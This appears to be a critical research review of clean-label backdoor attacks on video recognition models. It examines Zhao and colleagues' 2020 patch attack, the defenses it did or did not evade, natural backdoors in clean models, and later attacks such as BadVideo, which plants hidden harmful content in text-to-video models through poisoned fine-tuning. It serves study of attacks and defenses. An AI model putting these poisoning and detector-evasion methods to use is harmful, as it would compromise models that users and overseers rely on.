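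Yang and colleagues' trigger may have worked where the small checkerboard failed on correctly labeled images because it covers the whole image. Cropping can't remove it, and every part of the network's input contains it. The attack was less efficient on IN-100, a harder dataset, where they poisoned 520 images, 0.4% of the training set, for a success rate of just over 83%. If the 100 classes are about equal in size, that is roughly 40% of the target class, more than the 30% that Zhao and colleagues usually poisoned. An unusual pattern can evidently be as easy to learn as one that resembles the target class if it is spread widely enough. Yang and colleagues tested only images, so their results don't show whether an unusual pattern would work as a patch in the corner of a video.

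There is also a mathematical result on when a clean-label trigger carries over to other classes. Carrying over is not automatic, because the training set contains no example from another class with both the trigger and the target label. A model can fit the training data perfectly and still ignore the trigger on a video of someone biking. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved that the trigger will carry over, with high probability, under three conditions:

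- The trigger is similar for inputs from all classes.
- Poisoning changes the model's response to the trigger by about the same amount whether the trigger appears alone or on an image.
- A cleanly trained network fails to recognize target-class examples that contain the trigger.

The error rate on inputs with the trigger then has an upper limit that depends on the training loss divided by the in-class poisoning rate, plus terms that are small if the conditions hold closely and the dataset is large. Poisoning fewer examples, or learning the poisoned ones less thoroughly, raises the limit.

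The 2020 attack meets these conditions only partly. Every video gets the same patch, so the trigger is similar across classes. But the patch makes a clean network more likely to recognize the target class, the opposite of what the proof requires. The perturbation hides the class, but the attacker leaves it out at test time, and the proof covers only alterations present in both training and testing. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the 2020 attack will work. It doesn't rule the attack out either, because a patch that already pushes a clean model toward the target class may succeed without any poisoning.

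## How well did the video attack work, and which defenses did it withstand?

On UCF-101, Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the earlier label-consistent attack. Both figures are for an I3D network, with "ApplyEyeMakeup" as the target class and 30% of its training videos poisoned. The attacks differed mainly in the trigger. Zhao and colleagues used a universal adversarial trigger in the form of a 20 × 20 patch.

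### Results on ten target classes

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten different target classes. Their attack's success rate ranged from 70.2% (for "HorseRace") to 91.3% (for "PlayingDhol"; a dhol is a kind of drum) and averaged 82%. The label-consistent attack's success rate ranged from 0.0% to 3.8% and averaged 1.2%. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they picked the ten classes, but the gap is so wide in every one that the choice hardly matters.

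*Stealthy 3D Poisoning Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Xie, Yan and Hong, 2022) presents a rival attack and lists success rates of 70.2% to 91.3% for the 2020 one. Xie and colleagues seem to have copied these numbers from the 2020 paper, so their table isn't an independent replication. Nine of their ten figures match the 2020 figures to the decimal, though they supposedly measure something else. In the 2020 paper, 76.2% is the success rate with "Biking" as the target class, while in the later paper it is the rate at which "Biking" videos are misclassified as "ApplyEyeMakeup".

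Zhao and colleagues report "no obvious decline" in clean accuracy, and even an occasional rise, but give no figures for the backdoored models. Overall accuracy is also insensitive to errors in any one of the dataset's 101 classes. A backdoored model that misclassified every clean video of the target class would lose only about one percentage point.

For single video networks, "Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models" gives numerical success rates only for I3D. It shows the CNN+LSTM results only as curves on a graph.

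### Patch size and the share of poisoned videos

The attack's success rate on "ApplyEyeMakeup" rose with patch size, from 61.2% at 16 × 16 to 82.2% at 20 × 20 and 93.7% at 28 × 28, and then leveled off. A 16 × 16 patch covers 0.5% of the frame, though the paper by Zhao and colleagues and the patent both give the figure as 0.005%. A 28 × 28 patch covers 1.6%, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a higher success rate requires a more conspicuous trigger.

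The attack's success rate stayed above 60% when the in-class poisoning rate was between 20% and 70%, but fell sharply outside that range and was almost zero at 100%. The drop at low rates is unsurprising, since the model trains on too few examples of the patch. The drop at high rates is stranger, because when Turner and colleagues altered a whole class on CIFAR-10, the model came to depend on the trigger completely.

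Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model trained without clean videos of the target class learns new features that are more noticeable than the patch. They don't identify these features, which could be the perturbations. At a poisoning rate of 100%, every training video in the class contains a perturbation, but the attacker leaves it out at test time. A model that had learned to recognize the class by its perturbations would then not respond to the patch. Poisoning the whole class with the patch alone would have tested this idea, but they report no such experiment.

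### What the patch and the perturbation each contributed

To separate the effects of the attack's two parts, Zhao and colleagues combined three kinds of trigger with three treatments of the videos. The triggers were the fixed pattern, a patch of random values that changed from frame to frame, and their own optimized patch. Each trigger measured 20 × 20 pixels, and the in-class poisoning rate was 30%.

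| Dataset | Trigger | No perturbation | "Targeted" | "Uniform" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Fixed pattern | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UCF-101 | Random patch | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| UCF-101 | Optimized patch | 61.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| HMDB-51 | Fixed pattern | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| HMDB-51 | Random patch | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| HMDB-51 | Optimized patch | 69.2% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The optimized patch accounted for most of the attack's success. Without any perturbation, it succeeded on well over half of the test videos. The perturbations added another 12 to 21 percentage points, but they could not make a fixed or random patch effective. The random patch's failure also rules out the explanation that a network sensitive to movement will respond to any flickering square in the corner.

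The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, because Zhao and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Each result depends on several random choices, including which videos the attacker poisons and how the search for the patch begins. On UCF-101, the fixed pattern with the "targeted" perturbation scored 0.0% in the table but 1.1% in the comparison of ten classes, apparently with the same settings. A variation of that size is too small to change the main result, but the "uniform" perturbation's 0.7-point lead on HMDB-51 could be due to chance.

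In describing this experiment, Zhao and colleagues also mistakenly name "ApplyEyeMakeup" as the target class for both datasets. HMDB-51 has no such class, and elsewhere they give its target as "brush hair".

### Optical flow and still images

Many video systems use a second network whose only input is optical flow. Optical flow is an estimate of how far and in which direction each point of the picture moves between one frame and the next. Zhao and colleagues pasted the patch into the color videos, computed the optical flow from the patched videos, and averaged the predictions of a color network and a flow network. The attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on the color network, 15.2% on the flow network and 54.7% on the two combined.

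The researchers attribute the weak result on optical flow to having optimized the patch only for color. Still, 15.2% is far above chance, so some of the patch's effect evidently survives the conversion to optical flow. They poisoned 70% of the target class in this test instead of the usual 30%, and gave no reason. An attacker who knew about the flow network could try to optimize the patch for both networks, so the figure for the two combined may underestimate the danger. Hammoud and colleagues found that an attack weakened similarly when a system combined picture and sound by adding the predictions of one poisoned model and one clean model.

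The attack also worked on still images. Zhao and colleagues tested it on VOC2012, which has 20 classes and images of 224 × 224 pixels. They attacked a ResNet50 with a 30 × 30 patch and halved the perturbation limit from 16 to 8 out of 255. With five randomly chosen target classes and poisoning rates of up to 30%, their attack did better than the label-consistent attack, though they show these results only on a graph. The test supports their view that the optimized patch helps when images are large and examples are few, whether or not the data is video.

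### Data augmentation

Zhao and colleagues describe the attack in their abstract as "resistant to state-of-the-art backdoor defense/detection methods". They tested three defenses, and the results varied too much for "resistant" to describe them all.

Data augmentation is the simplest defense. During training, the victim randomly crops, rotates or skips frames, mainly to make the model more accurate. A crop can also cut off the trigger patch in the corner, and a rotation can distort it. Augmentation reduced the attack's success rate from 82.2% to 56.3%.

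Zhao and colleagues argue that the attacker can make up the loss "by simply increasing the poisoning percentage". They didn't test this, and their results give some reason to doubt it. They call 30% the best poisoning rate for the attack without augmentation, and the success rate eventually falls as the attacker poisons more of the class.

They also discuss augmentation only for the poisoned training videos, but Hammoud and colleagues warned that cropping can remove a corner patch at test time too.

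Zhao and colleagues cite a success rate of 68.1% with 0.001% of the entire dataset poisoned to show how powerful the trigger is. This can't be right, because 0.001% of UCF-101 is only 0.13 of a video. They probably wrote a fraction and added a percent sign, which would also explain the patch size of 0.005%. The success rates on their graphs run from 0 to 1.0 and have a percent sign too. A fraction of 0.001 would mean 0.1% of the dataset, or about a tenth of the target class. But that conflicts with their statement that the success rate falls sharply when the attacker poisons less than 20% of the class. In the patent, Jiang and colleagues repeat the 0.001% figure.

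### Spectral signatures

Another defense looks for poisoned examples in the training set. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry showed that backdoor attacks tend to leave a trace in the features a network learns. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies this defense to models that process computer code.

The defender first trains a model on the suspect data. For each class, the defender then takes the list of features R(x) that the model computes for every example x and subtracts the class average R̂. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction v along which the results vary most. The score of each example is

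τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose a class has five videos and the network computes only two features. Four clean videos have the features (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and a poisoned one has (6.5, 1.5). The average is (2.5, 1.5). The videos vary most along the first feature because the poisoned one lies so far from the others. The clean videos score 2.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 0.25, while the poisoned video scores 16. The method works only if the poisoned examples stand out like this. If they have the same features as the clean ones, the direction of greatest variation is unrelated to the attack.

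Zhao and colleagues applied the defense to the I3D model and the 101 training videos of "ApplyEyeMakeup".

| What the attacker added to 30 videos | Poisoned videos removed | Clean videos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and perturbation | 28 of 30 | 2 of 71 |
| Patch only | 29 of 30 | 1 of 71 |
| Perturbation only | 12 of 30 | 18 of 71 |

The defense found nearly all of the videos with the patch. When the attacker added only the perturbation, the defense did little better than picking 30 of the 101 videos at random, which would remove about nine poisoned ones. The patch therefore makes the attack effective but also makes the poisoned videos easier to detect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attack may widely separate poisoned and clean videos in the network's feature space.

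In each case the defense removed exactly 30 videos, the number the attacker had poisoned. This favored the defender, because a real one wouldn't know that number, though a cautious one could remove more videos and accept losing some clean ones.

Zhao and colleagues reply that their attack still succeeds more than 40% of the time when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. On UCF-101, this doesn't counter the detection result, because the target class makes up only about 1% of the training set, so nearly every version of the attack poisons less than 1% of the data. That includes the version with 30 poisoned videos, of which the defense found 28. The reply would be stronger if they had shown that the defense misses poisoned videos when there are fewer of them, but they tested it only at the 30% rate. They also don't report training a new model after the removal, so they don't show whether the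 two remaining videos would have been enough for the attack.

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* is more careful outside its abstract. The introduction claims only that existing methods can't completely stop the attack, and the conclusion calls the attack resistant "to some extent".

Poisoned data with correct labels can be hard to find. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha and colleagues tested the spectral signatures defense against a clean-label attack on images. Their poisoned images look like the target class and don't visibly contain the trigger. The defender knew which class to search and could flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. For most of the class pairs tested, the defense found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half. Saha and colleagues explain that the features of the poisoned images hardly differed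 from those of the clean ones.

Xie and colleagues report a result for video that seems to contradict the one from 2020. Against their own attack, the spectral signatures defense found about 11% of the poisoned videos and wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean ones, and they report similar results for the 2020 attack. They say they tested 200 poisoned videos from UCF-101 together with 800 clean "target videos", but a UCF-101 class has only about 130 clips, so the clean videos must have come from several classes. If Xie and colleagues scored them all together, the direction of greatest variation may have reflected the differences between actions instead of the trigger. The 2020 test is better evidence about the 2020 attack because it used one class and gave a full count of what the defense removed.

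### Neural Cleanse

Spectral signatures require access to the training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to inspect a finished model. It assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class, so that inputs need a much smaller change to be classified as that class than as any other.

For each class, the defender uses gradients to search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean inputs to that class. The defender then checks whether one class needs an unusually small pattern by computing an anomaly index, which is the distance of a class's pattern size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. An index above 2 means the model probably has a backdoor.

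If the pattern sizes for five classes are 100, 90, 105, 95 and 40, the median is 95. The sizes differ from it by 5, 5, 10, 0 and 55, and the median difference is 5. The last class has an index of 55 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 7.4, so the defender would suspect a backdoor targeting that class.

The backdoored I3D model that Zhao and colleagues tested had an anomaly index below 2, so Neural Cleanse did not flag it. They think the target class doesn't stand out because the patterns Neural Cleanse finds for the other classes affect the network's features in much the same way as their patch does. This is plausible, since they built the patch with the same kind of gradient search that Neural Cleanse uses.

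Evading Neural Cleanse is the attack's clearest success against the three defenses, but it was tested with only one target class and one patch size. The experiment also doesn't include a video backdoor that Neural Cleanse does detect, so the method may work poorly on I3D in general. It was designed for images, where it searches a single picture instead of 64 frames. Xie and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse also missed their own attack on I3D and on C3D, an earlier network with three-dimensional filters, but they don't show a video backdoor that it caught either.

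### Later tests of the same attack

Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the design of the victim's network, and they didn't test the attack without that knowledge. Xie and colleagues tested that case with C3D and I3D, preparing poisoned videos with one network and training the other on them. They report a success rate of only 8.6% for the 2020 attack on UCF-101. The attack may therefore be of little use to someone who has to guess the victim's design.

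Their other tests also expose weaknesses. They pruned C3D with a method that removes neurons suspected of being part of the backdoor. Removing 30% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer reduced the 2020 attack's success rate from 84.2% to 30.4%. They also tried AdvIT, a detector that examines videos at test time. It estimates the movement between frames, reconstructs some frames from that estimate, and compares them with the real ones. The reconstruction fails at a patch of colored noise that changes in every frame, because the noise doesn't follow the movement in the scene.

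The detector AdvIT separated patched videos from clean ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of 98.5% on UCF-101 and 99.3% on HMDB-51. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen patched video as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%. People noticed the patch less reliably. Students who compared videos with and without it saw a difference in 157 of 246 pairs (63.8%), and someone checking a real dataset would not have the original for comparison.

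These results come from researchers who wanted to show that their own attack was better. They also wrongly describe the 2020 attack as matching each poisoned video to a particular video from another class, so it is unclear how faithfully they reproduced it. The AdvIT result depends least on the reproduction, since the detector examines only the patch and not the training.

Outsiders can check part of the original work with the code that Zhao and colleagues published. Its instructions cover I3D on UCF-101, with separate scripts to train a clean model, compute the patch, perturb the videos, train the backdoored model and test it, but they list no scripts for the three defenses. The published results also omit the patch's success rate on a model trained only on clean videos, a basic control that outsiders could run with this code.

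## Did poisoning plant the backdoor, or do clean models already obey the trigger?

Zhao and colleagues designed their patch to fool a clean model, and patterns that mislead one network often mislead others. The patch may therefore have achieved some of its 82.2% success rate on UCF-101 without any poisoned videos.

A victim can solve the problem by removing the poisoned videos if poisoning creates the model's response to the patch, but not if clean models respond to the patch anyway. In that case, the attack would be an ordinary adversarial patch, used only at test time, and the attacker would never have needed access to the training set.

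### The missing control

Testing the patch on a second model, trained only on clean videos, would separate the two explanations. This model would have the victim's design but a new random initialization. The test would paste the same patch onto test videos from the other 100 classes and count how many the model assigns to the target class. The attacker fitted the patch to the first model, so the success rate there would be misleadingly high. If the patch succeeded 5% of the time on the second model, poisoning would account for 77 of the 82 percentage points, but if it succeeded 60% of the time, poisoning would account for only 22.

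Zhao and colleagues don't report testing the trigger on a clean model. They compared their patch with a random one and, with no perturbation, their patch had a success rate of 61.1% and the random patch 2.2%. This shows that the patch's pixel values matter, but both models had trained on poisoned videos. Their graph of success rate against poisoning rate would include a clean model if it began at zero, but they don't state a success rate for that point.

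Perturbing the poisoned training videos raised the attack's success rate by 12 to 21 percentage points. The attacker doesn't use these perturbations at test time, so a clean model's response to the patch can't explain the gain. Unless the patches differed or the gain was due to chance, at least that much of the success came from what the model learned from the poisoned videos.

The success rate fell sharply when the attacker poisoned less than 20% of the class, which suggests that the patch does little on a nearly clean model. But Zhao and colleagues report a 68.1% success rate with 0.001% of the dataset poisoned, which conflicts with this even if 0.001% is a misprint for 0.1%.

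At the other extreme, the attack almost completely failed when the attacker poisoned every video in the target class. This doesn't show that the patch would have no effect on a clean model, because the poisoned model had never seen a clean video of that class. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the patch imitates features a model learns from clean videos. If so, a model trained only on clean videos should respond to it to some extent.

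The Neural Cleanse test supports the same conclusion. The target class did not stand out, so the 100 unpoisoned classes evidently had patterns of their own that were not unusually large by comparison. On the other hand, Xie and colleagues measured a success rate of only 8.6% when the victim's network differed in design from the attacker's. If the patch rarely works on a poisoned model of another design, it is unlikely to work on a clean one.

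### Patterns that already work on clean models

A year later, some of the same researchers looked directly for patterns that clean models respond to, in images rather than video. In *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to show what a network has learned about a whole class, such as "airplane". They looked for a small set of pixels that would make the network classify any picture as an airplane.

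The search starts from a single picture, the canvas. This is usually a photograph of an airplane that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. A mask m, with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, mixes the canvas x_c with a picture x_n from another class:

x̃ = m · x_c + (1 − m) · x_n

Where the mask is 1, the mixed picture shows the canvas, and where it is 0, it shows the other picture. Every value starts at 0.5. The search changes only the mask, using many different pictures x_n, to minimize

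−log f_y(x̃) + α · (1/n) Σ |mᵢ|

Here f_y is the probability that the network gives to "airplane", and n is the size of the image. The second term, the sparsity loss, penalizes every canvas pixel that the mask replaces. Without it, the mask could rise to 1 everywhere and replace the whole canvas with the airplane. Zhao and colleagues set α to about 0.2. At the end, they kept only the pixels with the highest mask values, usually 5% of the image. They repeated the search on several canvases and chose the pattern with the lowest loss.

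This search can only choose which pixels to copy from an existing picture, so it is much more restricted than the 2020 search, which could give each pixel in the patch any color.

The researchers scored each pattern by its "predictive power", which is the share of other-class pictures that the network assigns to the target class when the pattern is added, divided by the network's accuracy on the target class. For "airplane" on CIFAR-10, the 5% pattern scored 0.745 and the network's accuracy was 95.3%, so the network labeled about 71% of other pictures as airplanes when they contained the pattern. The averages below are for clean ResNet-50 networks, over all ten CIFAR-10 classes and 50 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

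| Share of the image covered | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| 2% | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| 3% | 0.258 | 0.322 |
| 5% | 0.591 | 0.701 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.936 |

Zhao and colleagues summarized the 5% result as roughly 60% of the predictive information that the network had learned. This isn't a 60% attack success rate, because the score divides a pattern's success rate by the network's accuracy on real pictures of the class, which raises the score of any class that the network recognizes poorly. For example, the network recognized only 26% of the real pictures of chains, so a pattern that worked on 62% of other pictures scored 2.385. Without the division, the average success rate is about 56% on CIFAR-10 and about half on ImageNet.

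They concluded that networks trained on clean data "may also have 'backdoors'", since anyone could paste these patterns onto a picture and use them as triggers. They expected such an attack to be weaker than one with a planted trigger.

They also ran a version of the missing control for a different attack, *BadNets*. They used it to backdoor CIFAR-10 models, then used their search to recover the triggers. Patterns covering 1% of the image were highly predictive on the backdoored models but didn't work on clean ones, while patterns found on clean models also worked on backdoored ones. So a small pattern that works on one model but fails on clean models suggests that someone planted it.

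The patch in the 2020 video attack covered 0.8% of the frame. Patterns from clean image models had almost no effect at 1% coverage, but the video patch might still affect clean models because its colors were free to vary.

### Are these patterns different from universal perturbations?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint change, spread over the whole image, that makes a network misclassify most pictures. It can also steer them toward a chosen class, so it resembles a class-wise pattern. Zhao and colleagues argued that a perturbation exploits "unlearned" regions, where the network is weak because it learned little in training. Their own method, by contrast, finds class-wise patterns without altering the canvas, so it has to find pixels that the network has learned well.

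The pictures partly support this. Many of the patterns contain recognizable parts of objects, and patterns cut from a plain white canvas, which have no color or texture, predicted about as well as the others. The universal perturbations for ImageNet looked more abstract, though those for CIFAR-10 also contained object shapes.

The scores don't distinguish the patterns from universal perturbations. In a direct comparison, patterns that completely changed 5% of the pixels scored 0.609 on CIFAR-10 and 0.623 on ImageNet. Universal perturbations that changed each color value by at most 8 out of 255 scored 0.621 and 0.607. With a limit of 32, they scored 0.982 and 0.944. The comparison also favors the patterns, because Zhao and colleagues divided the patterns' scores by the network's accuracy but used the plain success rate for the perturbations. There is also no obvious way to equate changing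 5% of the pixels completely with changing all of them faintly.

Another of their tests raises doubts about how much the recognizable shapes matter. When they added a penalty that made the patterns smoother, the score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.609 to 0.302 at the stronger setting. They attributed the drop to the loss of "predictive background noise". About half of the patterns' effect may therefore come from speckle that means nothing to a person, much as in an adversarial perturbation.

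Zhao and colleagues also let the search change the colors of the canvas, which makes the method similar to the 2020 patch search. On ImageNet, most of the chosen pixels were then in the four corners of the image. They took this as a sign that the corners are the least learned and most vulnerable regions. But these patterns were not more effective. The score for "tabby" fell from 0.547 to 0.164, and the scores for "analog clock" and "bagel" fell slightly.

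This account does not fit well with the one from 2020. Zhao and colleagues placed the video patch in a corner, optimized its colors to fool a network, and said that it reflected the "inherent pattern of the target class". By their 2021 reasoning, such a patch would mostly exploit what the network had failed to learn. Testing both kinds of pattern on separately trained clean models would help decide between the two accounts, because a quirk of one network should transfer less well than something every network learns from the data. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues exchanged class-wise patterns only between clean and backdoored models, and they reported no transfer test for universal perturbations.

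### Narcissus and its clean column

Narcissus, the clean-label image attack by Zeng and colleagues, raises the same question. The attacker computes its faint trigger δ from target-class images alone, looking for

δ* = arg min over δ of Σ L(f(x + δ), t)

where the sum runs over images x that already belong to the target class t, and f is the attacker's substitute network. The search takes about 1,000 gradient steps, and after each one the attacker cuts every value back to at most 16 out of 255. The result makes target-class images look even more typical of their class, so Zeng and colleagues describe the trigger as pointing toward the "inside" of the class. They argue that this direction depends mostly on the target class itself, and much less on where a particular network draws the boundaries between classes.

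For the test on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they first trained the substitute network on Caltech-256, a collection that shares no classes with it. The target class was "bullfrog". The attack succeeded 85.81% of the time with only 0.05% of all training images poisoned, but those made up 10% of the 500 bullfrog images. The attack also worked when the attacker and the victim used different network designs. Across nine pairings of three designs on CIFAR-10, it succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time.

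A trigger that works on so many networks might also work on clean ones. Zeng and colleagues reasoned that adding the trigger δ to any input should make the target class more likely. In their main results, they report success rates for a clean model of 0.44% on CIFAR-10, 0.00% on the face dataset PubFig and 0.13% on Tiny-ImageNet. If they measured these with the Narcissus trigger, poisoning accounts for nearly all of the attack's success.

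However, they don't say which trigger they used, and the numbers are about what a clean model would produce with no trigger. The clean CIFAR-10 model got 4.41% of test images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get 0.49% of the images. The same calculation gives 0.18% for Tiny-ImageNet and 0.08% for PubFig. The column may therefore show only the normal error rate. In another table, where they tested a defense at several poisoning rates, they entered "NA" for the success rate at 0%.

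The checkerboard attack by Yang and colleagues largely avoids this uncertainty. They designed the trigger without using a neural network or choosing a target class, so there is no obvious reason for a clean model to associate it with the class an attacker picks. The attack's high success rate on CIFAR-10 is therefore good evidence that clean-label poisoning can plant a backdoor by itself.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

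In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) call backdoors that nobody planted "natural backdoors". By their definition, an accurate model has a backdoor if one fixed change to the input sends most examples to a wrong class while a person would still classify them correctly. The definition applies whether or not anyone poisoned the training data. They examined 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, found at most 65.

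In one of their examples, a patch close in size to the video patch covered 0.9% of the image and made a clean VGG16 network trained on ImageNet classify 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images as the target class. Patterns of about that size had no effect in the 2021 study, where the colors had to come from a photograph. A small patch can evidently control a clean image model's predictions if the attacker can freely choose the patch's colors.

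That patch was fitted to the model it attacked, but Tao and colleagues also tested how well triggers carry over to other models. They computed triggers on three clean CIFAR-10 models at once and tried them on other clean models with different designs. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The video study lacks essentially this control, which showed that clean image models can obey a trigger without any poisoning. However, fitting a trigger to three models probably helps it carry over, and Zhao and colleagues used only one.

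Whether a clean model's natural weakness to a trigger counts as a "backdoor" depends partly on the definition. An attacker can choose almost any trigger for a planted backdoor, but for a natural one must use whatever the search finds. Tao and colleagues acknowledged that natural backdoors resemble universal perturbations, but considered those a narrower category, limited to faint changes and with no chosen target class. They found that methods for removing planted backdoors did little against natural ones, which use features the model learned from normal data. Retraining one model on freshly generated patches worked better, cutting the success rate of patch triggers from 95.0% to 26.9% while lowering accuracy by two points.

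Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, use the term "backdoor" even more broadly. Their tool sends images to a classifier and has access only to its outputs. It searches for small image changes that make the outputs differ consistently between two groups the classifier was never meant to distinguish. They used it to distinguish letters with a handwritten-digit classifier and to sort faces by demographic group with a filter for sexual images. No trigger leads to a target class, so the method exploits a model's existing biases more than a backdoor in the usual sense.

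The largest comparison of planted and unplanted triggers comes from TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which teams competed to tell poisoned models from clean ones. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment on traffic-sign classifiers. The evaluators computed adversarial patches for clean and poisoned models and found similar success rates on both. The main exception was a group of small patches on poisoned models that succeeded more than 80% of the time. Many of these reproduced a planted trigger. Once the evaluators excluded patches that overlapped with planted triggers, none of the remaining patches of the planted kind passed 80%. The planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues concluded that planted triggers are "effectively a different class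 of attack", though they warned that the natural weaknesses could still be dangerous.

The evaluators also put patches in the top right corner of the image, away from the sign, much as the video attack used the bottom right. Patches covering 0.4% of the image typically succeeded less than 20% of the time, those covering 1.6% did much better, and those covering 3.5% were consistently effective. The video patch covers 0.8%, between the two smaller sizes. The evaluators fitted each patch to the model they then attacked, which makes success easier, but many of those models had also been trained on adversarial examples, which makes it harder. If video networks behave similarly, the 2020 patch would probably work on a separately trained clean model some of the time, but well under 82% of the time.

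## What have later studies of video backdoors found?

Since 2020, researchers have planted backdoors in models that generate video, trace objects through it and predict what a car's camera will record next. Most of these attacks require more control than Zhao and colleagues gave their attacker, who could only add correctly labeled videos to the training set. Some later attackers use false labels, and others train the model themselves.

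### A trigger spread over time

In 2024, Li and colleagues presented a trigger for action recognition that exists only across a sequence of frames. They objected to adding triggers to each frame separately, because a defense made for images can find those triggers one frame at a time. They also wrongly described the 2020 patch as identical in every frame.

The method treats a video v as a weighted sum of fixed patterns bₙ, much as a musical chord is a sum of pure tones:

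v = Σ rₙbₙ

In the main version, which uses the discrete Fourier transform, each pattern is a wave that runs across the picture and through time. The attacker chooses a set I of these patterns, adds the same amount δ to each of their weights, and rebuilds the video:

v′ = Σ (rₙ + δ · 1[n ∈ I]) bₙ

The term 1[n ∈ I] is 1 for the chosen patterns and 0 for all others. A final step returns the pixel values to the range from 0 to 255.

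Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in four successive frames, and the attacker uses one pattern, (1, 0, −1, 0), with δ = 4. The pixel's brightness becomes 104, 100, 96 and 100. No single frame looks unusual, but a video network can learn how the brightness changes across the frames. The real attack changes the weights of 6,250 patterns at once.

Li and colleagues say they changed frequencies 35 to 44 along the time axis, but their clips have 32 frames and therefore only 32 such frequencies, numbered 0 to 31. Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper would have to guess what they did.

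Their attacker doesn't need to know the network's design but uses false labels. They put the trigger on 20% of the training videos. On UCF-101, the attack succeeded between 96.9% and 99.4% of the time against four convolutional networks. On HMDB-51 the range was 85.0% to 99.6%, and on 50 classes of Greek sign language the success rate was at least 99.5%. Clean accuracy usually dropped by a few points, but by more than seven in two cases. The attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time when the victim's system skipped half of the frames.

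Li and colleagues then tried eight defenses on a SlowFast network trained on UCF-101 and compared their trigger with the five image triggers that Hammoud and colleagues had adapted to video. The table gives the results for three of the defenses. Neural Cleanse flags a class with an index above 2. STRIP blends a test video with clean images and flags the video if the model's prediction stays unusually certain. Neural attention distillation, which Ma helped develop, is meant to repair a backdoored model.

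| Trigger | Neural Cleanse index | Triggered videos caught by STRIP | Attack success after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 134.1 | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| Blended image | 173.1 | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| Wave pattern | 269.2 | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Slight warp | 166.7 | 24.5% | 2.1% |
| Frequencies within each frame | 3.4 | 24.9% | 1.2% |
| Spread over time | 0.1 | 25.7% | 86.1% |

The first column shows that Neural Cleanse can detect some video backdoors, which the 2020 study had left open. Its failure to detect the 2020 patch is therefore stronger evidence that the patch itself is hard to detect. The comparison is loose, however, because Li and colleagues used a different network and false labels, and they searched only ten of the 101 classes, including the real target, to save computing time.

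Two other detectors that try to reconstruct triggers also missed the trigger spread over time. STRIP missed it too, but STRIP missed the warp and the within-frame frequencies just as often, so a trigger doesn't need to be spread over time to get past that defense. The contrast between the last two rows is the best evidence that the time dimension matters. Both triggers alter frequencies, but only the one confined to single frames set off Neural Cleanse and disappeared under distillation. That trigger was also slightly fainter, which may explain part of the difference.

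The remaining defenses did little. Pruning left the attack's success rate at 86.8%. A simplified version of a method that changes the training procedure left it at 97.3% and cut clean accuracy from 81.0% to 41.9%. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned videos, but it found none of those with the white square either.

Li and colleagues also found that the backdoored models responded to lower frequencies that the researchers had never altered during training. They attribute this to the final step, which clips pixel values and so slightly disturbs every frequency. This side effect might help a defender, who wouldn't have to guess the exact frequencies, but they left that question open.

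### Attackers who train the model

*BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a text-to-video model, which generates a video from a written prompt. A user downloads the model and pays an outside company to fine-tune it, much like the user in *BadNets*. The company adds a trigger to some training captions and pairs them with altered videos. A prompt with the trigger then produces roughly the video the user asked for, but with harmful content in details that the prompt left open.

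Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of harmful content. The first splits an offensive word between early and late frames. The second shows a political billboard in the background that gradually turns into an insult, and the third slowly makes the whole scene more disturbing. In each case the harm develops over time, so a filter that checks frames one by one may miss it.

They fine-tuned two open models, LaVie and Open-Sora, on 1,000 videos, 200 of them poisoned. The attack succeeds if a viewer finds the planted content in the video. Volunteers found it in 90.2% to 92.3% of LaVie's videos and 79.5% to 93.5% of Open-Sora's. After further fine-tuning on clean data, a language model that can process images still judged the success rate to be above 80%.

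Without the trigger, video quality stayed close to that of a model fine-tuned on clean data, but triggered videos matched the prompt less well. Open-Sora's triggered videos kept the requested content 71% to 75% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the clean fine-tuned model, so an attentive user might notice a problem.

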